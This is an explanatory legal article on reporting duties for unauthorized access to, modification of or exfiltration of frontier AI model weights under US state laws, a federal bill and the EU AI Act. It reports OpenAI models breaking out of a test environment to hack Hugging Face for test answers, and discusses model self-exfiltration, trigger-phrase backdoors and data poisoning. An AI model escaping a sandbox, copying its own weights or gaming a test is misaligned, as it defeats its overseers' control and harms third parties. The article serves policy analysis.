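# When unauthorized access to AI model weights must be reported by law

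## Model weights and the laws that require incident reports

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Several governments now require the companies that build the most capable models to report certain accidents and attacks, which can include theft of the weights. Rules in California and the European Union already apply, laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027, and a bill is pending in Congress. These measures differ on whether a company must report the theft of weights even if no one has been harmed.

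### What weights are and why a copy matters

A large language model turns the user's text into numbers, combines those numbers with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each word that might come next. The weights start out random. Training adjusts them, billions at a time, until the predictions are good, and their final values determine nearly everything the model can do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually shortened to SB 53, defines a model weight in much the same way, as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs".

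The software that runs the weights is short by comparison, and engineers can rewrite it or find a public equivalent. Anyone with a copy of the weights therefore effectively has the model, because the copy performs the same arithmetic on the same numbers as the original. Some developers deliberately publish their weights, and these models are called open-weight. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. At one or two bytes per parameter, its weights take up roughly three to six terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Running a model of that size takes a rack of specialized chips, but a thief can rent them.

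A developer may not notice that its model weights have been stolen, because copying leaves the original in place. Once the copy is on a machine the thief controls, the developer cannot delete it or count further copies. Training a new model does not disable the stolen one, whereas a bank can cancel a stolen card number when it issues another. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. The Next Web reported that it would require developers of models that cost $100 million or more to train to keep the technical capacity to throttle them or shut them down. This would not help much after a theft, because such a switch acts on servers the developer controls and a stolen copy runs elsewhere.

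Stealing a frontier model's weights lets a state avoid most of the work of building one, which takes more money, chips and researchers than most countries have. An intelligence service can also study a rival's model in private, or use it for hacking and surveillance without the developer seeing the queries. Criminals probably value this privacy more than avoiding the work of development. A company that sells access to its model can screen requests and close accounts, but it cannot apply those controls to a stolen copy, and a modest amount of further training can remove the model's learned refusals. Some thieves may never run the model and instead sell the weights or demand money for not publishing them.

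### The laws and the bill

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has been binding state law since January 2026. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The definition covers four kinds of incident, one of which concerns model weights. New York and Illinois later adopted this definition almost word for word.

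Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025, negotiated changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, published by the New York State Senate as *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one much closer to California's law. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. Commentary from 2025 therefore often describes provisions that the amendment removed.

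Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that it too takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties start only in 2028. The duty to report incidents appears to start when the Act takes effect, because the statute sets a 2028 start for safety frameworks and audits but no separate date for reports.

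The only federal measure is a proposed bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), short for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. Unlike the state laws, it would count unauthorized access to weights as a critical safety incident even if the access caused no injury. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties. Its sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill is a stand-alone piece of a broader package, the Great American AI Act.

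Its prospects looked poor in the autumn. In mid-September St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, reported that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon. Two days later Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, noted that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Any bill not enacted before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

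The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state, including American companies that offer their models there. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties and can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to models. Its unit responsible for the most capable models had 36 people, according to The Next Web. A political deal to trim the Act delayed most duties for "high-risk" AI systems to 2027 and 2028, but the powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

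A Code of Practice published in July 2025 supplements the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties. For companies that sign, the Code adds detail to the Act's general requirements, including deadlines for reporting a "serious incident", the Act's term for the events that providers must report.

### Who has to report

The American texts all define the models they cover by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A frontier model is a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips would need just under four months. The federal bill as introduced has a multiplication sign where the exponent should be, so its threshold, read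 literally, is 260 operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or has begun to.

The European threshold is ten times lower, as the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore normally covered by the European rules but by none of the American ones.

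| Text | Who must report | Who faces a penalty for not reporting | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only | $1 million, then $3 million |
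| FRONTIER Act bill | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer | $1 million per violation, each day counting separately |
| EU AI Act | Every provider of a model with systemic risk | The same providers | 3% of global turnover |

In all three states, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large frontier developers can be penalized for failing to do so. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that has raised several billion dollars from investors and trained a model above the compute threshold, but has nothing on sale yet, must therefore report an incident but faces no penalty under these laws if it doesn't. The duty still has some force in California and Illinois, where an employee whose job covers the risk of such incidents may report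 the violation to the state's attorney general, and no frontier developer, large or not, may retaliate. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of this kind, as Morrison Foerster points out.

The federal bill would close that gap, because its penalty clause covers frontier developers of any size. Other duties in the bill depend on size. A frontier developer counts as "large" if, over the preceding 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would count as "very large" and would also have to undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside body.

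The New York law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities there when they do academic research. SB 53 has no express geographic limit, and Morrison Foerster thinks it may reach developers outside California.

A theft of weights partway through training arguably does not have to be reported. A company becomes a frontier developer when training begins, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If someone copies the weights after 6 × 10^25 operations, the law covers the company but arguably not the stolen file, even though a thief with enough chips could continue the training. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but do not require it.

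The thresholds may change. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. Under the federal bill, the Commerce Department could raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This restriction is odd because the bill also requires the department to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances let developers reach a given level of capability with less computing, which seems to be a reason to lower the threshold.

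### Securing weights and reporting their loss

The duty to secure weights is separate from the duty to report their loss. The state laws deal with security through the frontier AI framework, a public document in which a large frontier developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover cybersecurity practices for "unreleased model weights", and the developer must follow it. None of the three statutes sets a minimum level of protection. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but do not have to publish a framework. In Illinois, large developers will also have to report incidents for a year before they must publish one.

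The two duties also cover slightly different weights. Many companies let the public use a model through a website but keep the weights to themselves, and it is debatable whether such weights are "unreleased." The federal bill avoids this doubt by using "nonpublic" instead. The reporting clauses contain neither word and apply to the weights of any frontier model.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to maintain adequate cybersecurity and, as a separate duty, to report serious incidents. Signatories of the Code of Practice commit to protecting a model digitally and physically until they release it publicly or retire it, according to a summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

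So a well-defended company that has broken no security rule may still owe a report if a determined intelligence service steals its weights, while a careless company owes none if nothing has been stolen. The report is for people outside the company. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Those models were trying to get the answers to a test, not anyone's weights, but the same complaint applies to weight theft. A government that hears of a theft early can look for the thief while the evidence is fresh and warn likely targets, even though it cannot get the file back.

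### What a reporting rule has to settle

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer copies the weights onto a private drive in the week before leaving for a competitor. The engineer had permission to work with the file, so the rule has to specify whether opening, altering, or copying it counts, or only taking it out of the building. No one has been hurt, and perhaps no one will be for months. The weights clauses of the three state laws require a report only after an injury, so they don't cover this theft. A rule without that condition will lead to reports of many incidents that never cause harm.

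A reporting law also has to define when the deadline starts to run. If server logs record the copying of the weights on a Monday, a security analyst reads the logs on Thursday, and the company's lawyers take another two weeks to agree on what happened, the deadline could run from any of those points. The report might go to an emergency office, as in California, to a financial regulator, as in New York, or to the police, and each can do quite different things with it. The law also has to specify who may read the report and how much of it becomes public, because it will describe how the weights were copied, which could help other thieves.

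## What counts as access to, modification of, or exfiltration of weights

California, New York, Illinois and the federal bill all describe attacks on weights as "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of any frontier model. Only the state laws add the condition that someone must die or be injured.

California's definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, cover ordinary words such as "deploy" and "property" but not "access", "modification", "exfiltration" or "unauthorized". The Illinois law and the federal bill don't define those four words either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contains the New York wording. Until a regulator or a court rules on these words, developers have to rely on the words' ordinary meaning and context.

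### The three acts

Access to weights means reading them or gaining the ability to read them. It must include something short of copying, since otherwise there would be no need to list exfiltration separately. Modification means changing the numbers, usually without moving them. Exfiltration means copying or moving the weights out of the place where the developer keeps them.

"Unauthorized" must apply to access, modification, and exfiltration, although the word appears only before "access". Otherwise, a developer would have to report its own training, which modifies the weights at every step. Each act also needs its own authorization, since a company may let someone read the weights without letting them change the file or take it away.

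The text of the FRONTIER Act bill published by the U.S. House of Representatives defines a model weight almost exactly as California's law does. The bill uses "facilitates the determination" where California's law uses "helps determine", which seems to make no difference. Both definitions describe a single number, so someone who takes 5% of the file has taken model weights, even though nobody can run the model from that fraction.

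The definitions leave out source code, training data and the standing instructions that a company gives its model, because none of these is a number that training adjusts. They probably also leave out the optimizer state, which consists of running averages that developers save with the weights so they can resume training. Training changes these averages, but the model doesn't use them to compute its answers. A copy that a thief has compressed by rounding every weight to fewer digits is harder to classify. The rounded numbers aren't exactly the ones that training produced, but they give nearly the same outputs, and a court would probably treat them as the same weights.

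### The European definition

The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers models with systemic risk, defines "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" of a model from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorized actor. A hacker who reads the weights without copying them has therefore exfiltrated them under the Code, but has only accessed them under the American texts.

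The Code doesn't define "associated assets", and American law has no equivalent term. Decryption keys are the most likely example, and the optimizer state and the software that runs the model are plausible ones. Someone who steals only these has committed none of the three acts named in American law (access to, modification of, or exfiltration of weights).

The Code is narrower in requiring that the weights come from "secure storage". It probably still covers weights that a company had left on an unprotected server, because signatories agree to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A literal reading would exclude those weights, so a careless company would have less to report than a careful one. The definition doesn't mention modification either, but this matters little for direct tampering, since an attacker who rewrites the weights has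 had access to them.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, had a longer list than any of the present texts. According to the National Law Review, it covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of the weights. The amended act uses California's phrase instead, and most of the old items still fit under it. For example, an engineer might upload the weights to a public website by mistake, which would have been an inadvertent release under the first version. Although no outsider broke in, "exfiltration" still covers the upload, if a little awkwardly, because the engineer moved the weights out without the company's permission. But the present wording doesn't cover malicious use by a person who lawfully holds a copy of the weights.

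### When an act is unauthorized

A hacker with no permission is clearly unauthorized. Employees and business partners have some permission, and the texts don't explain whether exceeding it or breaking a contract makes their actions unauthorized.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court interpreted similar wording in the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A police sergeant who had permission to search a license-plate database had done so in return for money. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to obtain the information whatever his reasons. The decision doesn't bind anyone interpreting the AI laws, but its approach suits them. An engineer who is entitled to open the weights doesn't commit unauthorized access by opening them with a bad motive. The same reasoning would not protect an engineer who takes the weights home,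 because the AI laws list exfiltration as a separate act.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a Washington think tank's report on how Chinese companies use American models, defines "unauthorized" much more broadly. Its definition includes getting around any "technical, contractual, identity-verification, or geographic controls" that a provider imposes. CNAS is writing there about people who use a model, not people who hold its weights. If the definition were applied to weights, it would be a critical safety incident for a partner to run a licensed copy on one more server than the license allows.

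A more workable test is whether the developer had allowed the person to do what they did to the weights. Under this test, contract terms matter if they limit who may read, change or move the file, but not if they only cover price, the number of users or the topics of their questions. The permission must also come from someone entitled to give it. The Code's glossary lists senior management among possible insider threats, so an executive's approval does not necessarily make a transfer authorized.

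### Employees, partners and cloud hosts

An employee who copies the weights to a personal drive has exfiltrated them, even if the job involves opening the file every day. The Illinois General Assembly's text supports this reading because it requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer by "internal or external parties". Morrison Foerster reports the same clause in New York. The employee should also count under the Code. Its definition refers to an unauthorized actor rather than an unauthorized act, which might seem to exclude an employee with full access to the weights, but the chapter lists disgruntled employees as an insider threat and requires alerts when anyone copies parameters to a device that the company doesn't manage.

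None of these wordings depends on motive. The federal bill would require a report if someone broke company rules by taking a copy of the weights home to finish work over the weekend, just as it would if a spy took one.

Developers sometimes license their weights to a partner, such as a research laboratory or a customer that runs the model on its own machines. If the partner posts the file on the internet, as someone did in 2023 with weights that Meta had given to researchers, that is exfiltration, because the license allowed the partner to keep a copy but not to pass it on, and the American texts don't specify whose storage the weights have to leave. Strangers who download the file also have unauthorized access, though it makes sense to treat the leak and the downloads as one incident. If the partner keeps the file to itself but uses it for a purpose that the license forbids, the developer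 has a contract dispute and doesn't have to report it.

Weights are often kept on the servers of a cloud company that offers the model to its own customers. Stealing them from there is exfiltration, just as stealing them from the developer's own servers would be, but the American texts do not require the cloud company to report it. Illinois and New York require a developer to report incidents involving "its" frontier models, and the federal bill has an equivalent limit. Even a host that also builds frontier models, as Google does, has to report only incidents involving its own models.

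The developer may therefore have to report a theft that only its host can see. CNAS describes a similar problem with customers' requests. When someone uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may learn little or nothing about it. A developer in this position needs a contract that requires the host to tell it quickly about a break-in. The host could also report voluntarily, since Illinois and the federal bill both provide for reports from members of the public. In Europe the duty likewise falls on the model's provider. Signatories of the Code keep a registry of every device and location that holds their unreleased weights, so they should at least know which hosts to ask.

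### Break-ins without a clear theft

Suppose an intruder enters the storage system with an administrator's password, stays for two days and leaves no sign of having copied anything. The intruder could open the weights, which is access in the everyday sense, and this should count as unauthorized access. The missing record is weak evidence that nothing was copied, because an administrator can often delete logs or switch them off. An intruder who reached the office network but needed a second password to open the storage did not have access to the weights. An engineer who leaves the storage open to the internet overnight exposes the weights, but this does not count as access if the logs are intact and show no visitors, because there is no sign that anyone reached them.

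Encryption raises a different difficulty. Under the Code, signatories encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security, keep the keys on a dedicated security chip, and decrypt the weights only into memory that does not retain them. A thief who copies the disk gets a file that no existing computer can decrypt by trying keys. General breach-notification laws often exempt encrypted data if the key is safe, but the AI texts contain no such exemption. A reader might infer one, because nobody can run a model from the encrypted file alone.

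Still, the better view is that the thief has exfiltrated the weights but does not yet have access to them. The thief can keep the file for years and obtain the key later by bribery or another hack, perhaps without the developer noticing. Once the thief has the file, the developer can't protect it by changing the key. Under the Code, taking the file is a transfer of weights, and taking the key is probably a transfer of an associated asset.

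An intruder may also run the model without copying it. Paying customers run the model on the developer's servers too, and they would not normally be described as having access to the weights. The same applies to an intruder who steals a customer's account or finds an internal page for querying an unreleased model. Taking over the server itself is more serious because it usually lets the intruder read the weights from memory, which counts as access. Confidential computing, which the Code recommends where appropriate, uses special hardware to protect the memory from whoever controls the server.

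The first version of New York's act listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" separately from access to its weights, which supports the distinction between use and access. California's phrase does not cover unauthorized use. This gap matters because someone who runs an unreleased model without its safeguards can do much of what a thief could do, at least until the developer notices and cuts the connection. The federal bill has a separate category for "loss of control" of a model, which might cover some of these cases, but it doesn't define the term. The Code is broader, because it gives exfiltration and cyberattacks as examples of a serious cybersecurity breach, and its glossary makes clear that such lists are not complete.

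Tampering can do damage even if no weights are exfiltrated. An attacker who can write to the weights file can retrain the model slightly so that it behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, and then, for example, adds a security flaw to the code it is writing. This counts as modification under the American texts. The developer can detect the change by comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short number calculated from its contents, with one recorded earlier.

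An attacker can also change the weights indirectly, by corrupting the data the developer trains on. If the attacker planted the corrupt text on public websites, this is probably not unauthorized modification, because the developer still authorized the training run. An insider who slips corrupt examples into the training set is a closer case. The company approved training on the data it had chosen, not the insider's additions, so "unauthorized modification" is a fair description. The Code treats this kind of attack as sabotage, and signatories check their training data for signs of it.

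The American definitions do not cover failed attempts, but an attempt that fails partway may still include one of the three acts. If the attacker never got past the login page, none of them has occurred. If the attacker opened the storage but lost the connection before copying anything, that is access. If the connection broke after 2% of the file had been copied out, the attacker has exfiltrated some weights, even if they are useless. The Code uses the term "near miss" for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories don't have to report near misses individually, but a report on a serious incident must include any pattern of near misses that seems connected to it.

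### Models that copy themselves

The American texts don't specify who or what must do the exfiltrating, so they cover a model that copies its own weights to an outside server without permission. Developers now give AI agents engineering work, and an agent may hold credentials for moving weights between data centers. Such an agent has permission to make the transfers it is instructed to make, and it exceeds that permission if it sends the weights elsewhere, just as an employee would. The Code's definition explicitly covers self-exfiltration. Read literally, it even covers an agent that was following instructions, because "unauthorised" describes the other actors and not the model, but regulators are unlikely to read it that way.

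Developers also test whether their models will try to escape, and they can use a dummy file in place of the weights. A model that copies the dummy has not copied any weights. If the testers used the real file, whether the copying counts depends on whether the copy left the sandbox, the sealed environment in which they ran the test. The California and Illinois laws and the federal bill exempt evaluations only in their clauses on models that deceive their developers, so the exemption would not apply if a model sent its real weights out of the sandbox during a test.

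### Weights that are already public

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so a download is normally authorized. However, some licenses exclude certain users or uses, and the federal bill's reporting clause is not limited to nonpublic weights. Read literally, the clause might cover a download by someone the license excludes. This would be a poor result, because the developer has already made the weights public. The bill lists releasing weights among the deployment changes that can call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, so it treats release as the developer's own decision.

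If a hacker replaces the official download with a tampered file, that should count as modifying the weights, even though the originals were public. Weights that are public only because of a leak differ from weights the developer chose to release, since a leak gives nobody permission.

### Distillation and partial extraction

Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a capable model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies often do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. The new model has its own weights, which can differ in number and arrangement from those of the original. Its developer does not need to see the original weights.

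In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint warning about large-scale distillation of American models by Chinese firms. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew. They describe companies sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers and getting around geographic restrictions by sending requests through proxies called "transfer stations". They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Some of the dates in the warning look wrong, though this doesn't affect its description of the method. For example, the agencies say DeepSeek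 was collecting data from Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September of that year.

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation "unauthorized access", meaning access to the models, while the AI laws use a similar phrase for access to the weights. Nothing in this account of distillation amounts to access to, modification of or exfiltration of weights, so the American weights clauses don't require the targeted companies to report it. It isn't exfiltration under the Code's definition either, since no weights or associated assets leave secure storage. As CNAS points out, American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights, and distillation gets around those defenses because it doesn't need the weights. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download.

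Some members of Congress regard distillation as theft. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against it called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The scale of distillation also gives governments a reason to want to know about it. CNAS cites Anthropic's count of more than 16 million exchanges between Claude and three of the Chinese companies. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these exchanges amounted to 150 billion to 400 billion tokens.

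A clause written for stolen weights would fit distillation badly, though. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of fraudulent accounts to Moonshot alone. Many of those requests would have looked like ordinary use individually, and there is no obvious number at which they add up to an incident. The developer can also stop the extraction partway by closing the accounts, but it has no such option once someone has its weights. If governments want reports of distillation, a separate rule with its own threshold would work better.

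An attacker can occasionally recover actual weights from a model's outputs. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of production language models, including two of OpenAI's, by querying them. Anyone who did this to a frontier model without permission would hold model weights under the American definitions, which cover each number separately. It is less clear whether the attacker would have exfiltrated them, because the file never left storage and the attacker calculated the numbers from the model's answers. "Exfiltration" still seems the right word, because the attacker ends up with the same numbers as someone who copied that part of the file. The Code offers some support for this reading, since it recommends limiting the rate of output to reduce the risk of exfiltration through a model's interfaces. A distilled model is different because its developer has recovered none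 of the original numbers.

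## The injury condition in California, New York and Illinois law

California's clause on weights covers only access, modification or exfiltration "that results in death or bodily injury", according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the enacted law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

### The wording in the three states

The texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly repeat California's clause word for word, with the same commas. In all three acts, the injury condition follows the phrase "the model weights of a frontier model", so it applies to reading and altering the weights as well as taking them. The other three kinds of critical safety incident are also worded alike in all three acts. They are harm from a materialized catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and certain kinds of a model deceiving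 its developer.

Injury to any one person, anywhere, is enough. None of the laws defines "bodily injury", but they use "serious injury" elsewhere, so "bodily injury" presumably includes less serious injuries, such as a broken wrist. It probably excludes purely emotional distress, as courts usually do when interpreting the same words in insurance policies. Financial loss doesn't count, so the weights clause would not require a report if a gang used a stolen copy of the model to empty 100,000 bank accounts.

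### How the condition entered California's bill

In July 2025, California's SB 53 had no injury condition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the bill as amended on 8 July by its author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Under that version, any unauthorized access to model weights was a critical safety incident. The committee's amendments added a fifth kind of incident, when a model first crosses a danger threshold set by its developer, but did not change the clause on weights.

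Loss of control, by contrast, already had to cause some harm to be reportable under the July text. The drafters evidently thought a theft of weights was worth reporting even if it did no damage, but a loss of control was not. Amendments of 5 September removed that difference.

| Kind of incident | Text of 8 July 2025 | Text of 5 September 2025, later enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
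| Catastrophic risk | Harm once the risk materializes | The same, with a narrower definition of the risk |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury or financial or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside tests for deception | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |

When the bill returned to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 11 September, the staff listed thirteen changes that had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". One confined certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". Others dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis for the Assembly floor, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), repeats the harm item word for word. Neither document gives a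 reason for applying the change to stolen weights.

The industry objections quoted in the July analysis don't explain the change well either. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups complained of "vague triggers" and of having to report incidents at downstream companies, whose systems the original developer doesn't control. The complaint about downstream companies is fair for a customer's modified version of an open-weight model, but it has little to do with theft from the developer's own servers. There was also little time to discuss the change. The September analysis warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, and the governor signed the bill less than three weeks later.

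Parts of the law still fit the July version better. Both committee analyses describe a system in which "potential harms are identified and mitigated before escalating into catastrophes", and the enacted findings refer to "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The July amendments also added an emergency rule requiring developers to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In July, that rule would have covered the theft of weights by a group known to be planning an attack. Now the weights clause doesn't count the theft as a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt, so the emergency rule can protect only later victims under that clause.

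SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a second, wider definition, which counts access to weights that results in death, bodily injury, "or damage to, or loss of, property". The wording may be left over from an earlier draft, since the chapter also refers to foundation models where the reporting chapter refers to frontier models. This definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects and doesn't create a duty to report. But it makes it hard to argue that "bodily injury" in the reporting chapter was shorthand for harm in general, because the same law names property separately where property damage counts.

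New York and Illinois later adopted the injury condition too. Governor Hochul had objected that New York's first version, which could cover a theft before anyone was hurt, imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the amendments met her concerns by aligning the act with California's law, which brought in California's definition, including the injury condition. Illinois adopted the same definition in 2026. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, thinks the three laws look intentionally coordinated. Their agreement on injury is therefore weak evidence that each legislature considered stolen weights and reached the same view.

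### A theft followed by an injury

Suppose a thief copies a developer's weights in January 2027, when all three laws are in force, and the developer discovers the theft in March. In September a criminal group uses the stolen copy to write malware that shuts down a hospital. An ambulance has to take a patient to another town, and she loses her leg because of the delay. In November the police seize the group's server and show the developer a file, which the developer recognizes as its weights.

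In March the developer knows that someone has its model, and may even know who, but it owes no report under the weights clause in any of the three states. The theft becomes a critical safety incident in September, when the patient is injured. The duty to report arises only in November, when the developer learns that the injury was connected to its weights. The first official report therefore comes about ten months after the theft and eight months after the developer discovered it. If the hospital had stopped the malware in time, the duty would never have arisen, even though the group had the weights.

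Even in November the developer could dispute whether the theft "results in" the injury, which the laws don't define. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court interpreted "results from" in a federal drug law to mean that the death would not have happened without the drug. On that reading, the theft did not result in the injury if the group could have written the same malware with a free open-weight model, even though it actually used the stolen copy.

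In injury lawsuits, California courts apply a somewhat looser test: whether something was a substantial factor in the harm. SB 53 also provides for liberal construction in line with its purposes. The looser test seems better here, since the question is only whether the developer should report the incident to a state office, and reporting it doesn't make the developer liable for the patient's injury.

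Causation is hard to establish in such cases, even for investigators with full powers. In 2020 a ransomware attack closed the emergency department of a hospital in Düsseldorf, and a woman died after an ambulance took her to another city. German prosecutors considered a homicide case against the hackers but dropped it because they could not show that the delay in treatment had caused her death. A developer would have to answer the same medical question and also establish which model the hackers had used.

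Another argument is that the hackers, not the theft, caused the injury. In negligence cases, a later crime by someone else sometimes relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. Under that approach, the weights clause would cover almost nothing, because a stolen file is harmless until somebody uses it. New York's law does allow a large frontier developer to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a critical safety incident. This looks like a defense against blame for the harm. It would be odd if it also excused the developer from reporting, since the duty to report doesn't depend on fault.

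Read literally, the condition also covers some injuries that have little to do with AI. If a burglar injures a guard while carrying a disk of weights out of a data center, the exfiltration has arguably resulted in bodily injury. The developer would then have to report the theft, but would not have to if the burglar had injured nobody.

The injury condition works best for tampering. If an attacker alters a model that a hospital uses to check drug doses, and a patient gets the wrong dose, the developer or its customer still runs the system that gave the harmful answer, so the altered file and the record of the answer can be examined. The developer has no such evidence when someone uses a stolen copy to cause harm.

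### Why the developer may never learn of the injury

The November discovery in this example depends on luck. The developer can't see how the group uses the stolen copy. The hospital sees only the malware, and malware doesn't normally show which model helped write it. Detectives who find the weights may not recognize them, or may keep the evidence secret until trial. If a foreign intelligence service is using the copy, the people who know about the injury may never have a reason to tell the developer.

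Even if investigators find a text in the usual style of the developer's model, it could have come from an ordinary paid account or a distilled model, so the injury might have nothing to do with the theft. To connect the two, the developer would probably need the stolen weights file or a confession, and it can't search a suspect's computers.

None of the three laws expressly requires a developer whose weights have been stolen to look for people harmed as a result. In California the deadline runs from "discovering" a critical safety incident, which means discovering both the theft and an injury it caused. In New York and Illinois the deadline can also run from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. This standard is easier to meet, but the facts must still support a belief that the access caused an injury.

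A large frontier developer could partly fill this gap through its published framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The framework could include a promise to search for misuse after a theft, for instance by sharing the file's fingerprint with the police. But the laws leave the content of such promises to the developer.

The official procedure doesn't suit someone who wants to report the theft in March anyway. In all three states, the report must explain why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, and the theft doesn't yet qualify.

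### Theft as a catastrophic risk

A theft that injures nobody might still be reportable as harm from a catastrophic risk. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster to which a developer materially contributes through its "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The death, injury, damage or loss must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

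Some of this language could apply to stolen weights. The word "storage" covers a developer that stores its weights insecurely, and "property" includes intangible property, so it can include a trade secret. A frontier model's weights could well be worth more than $1 billion, so their theft might seem to be a catastrophe in itself.

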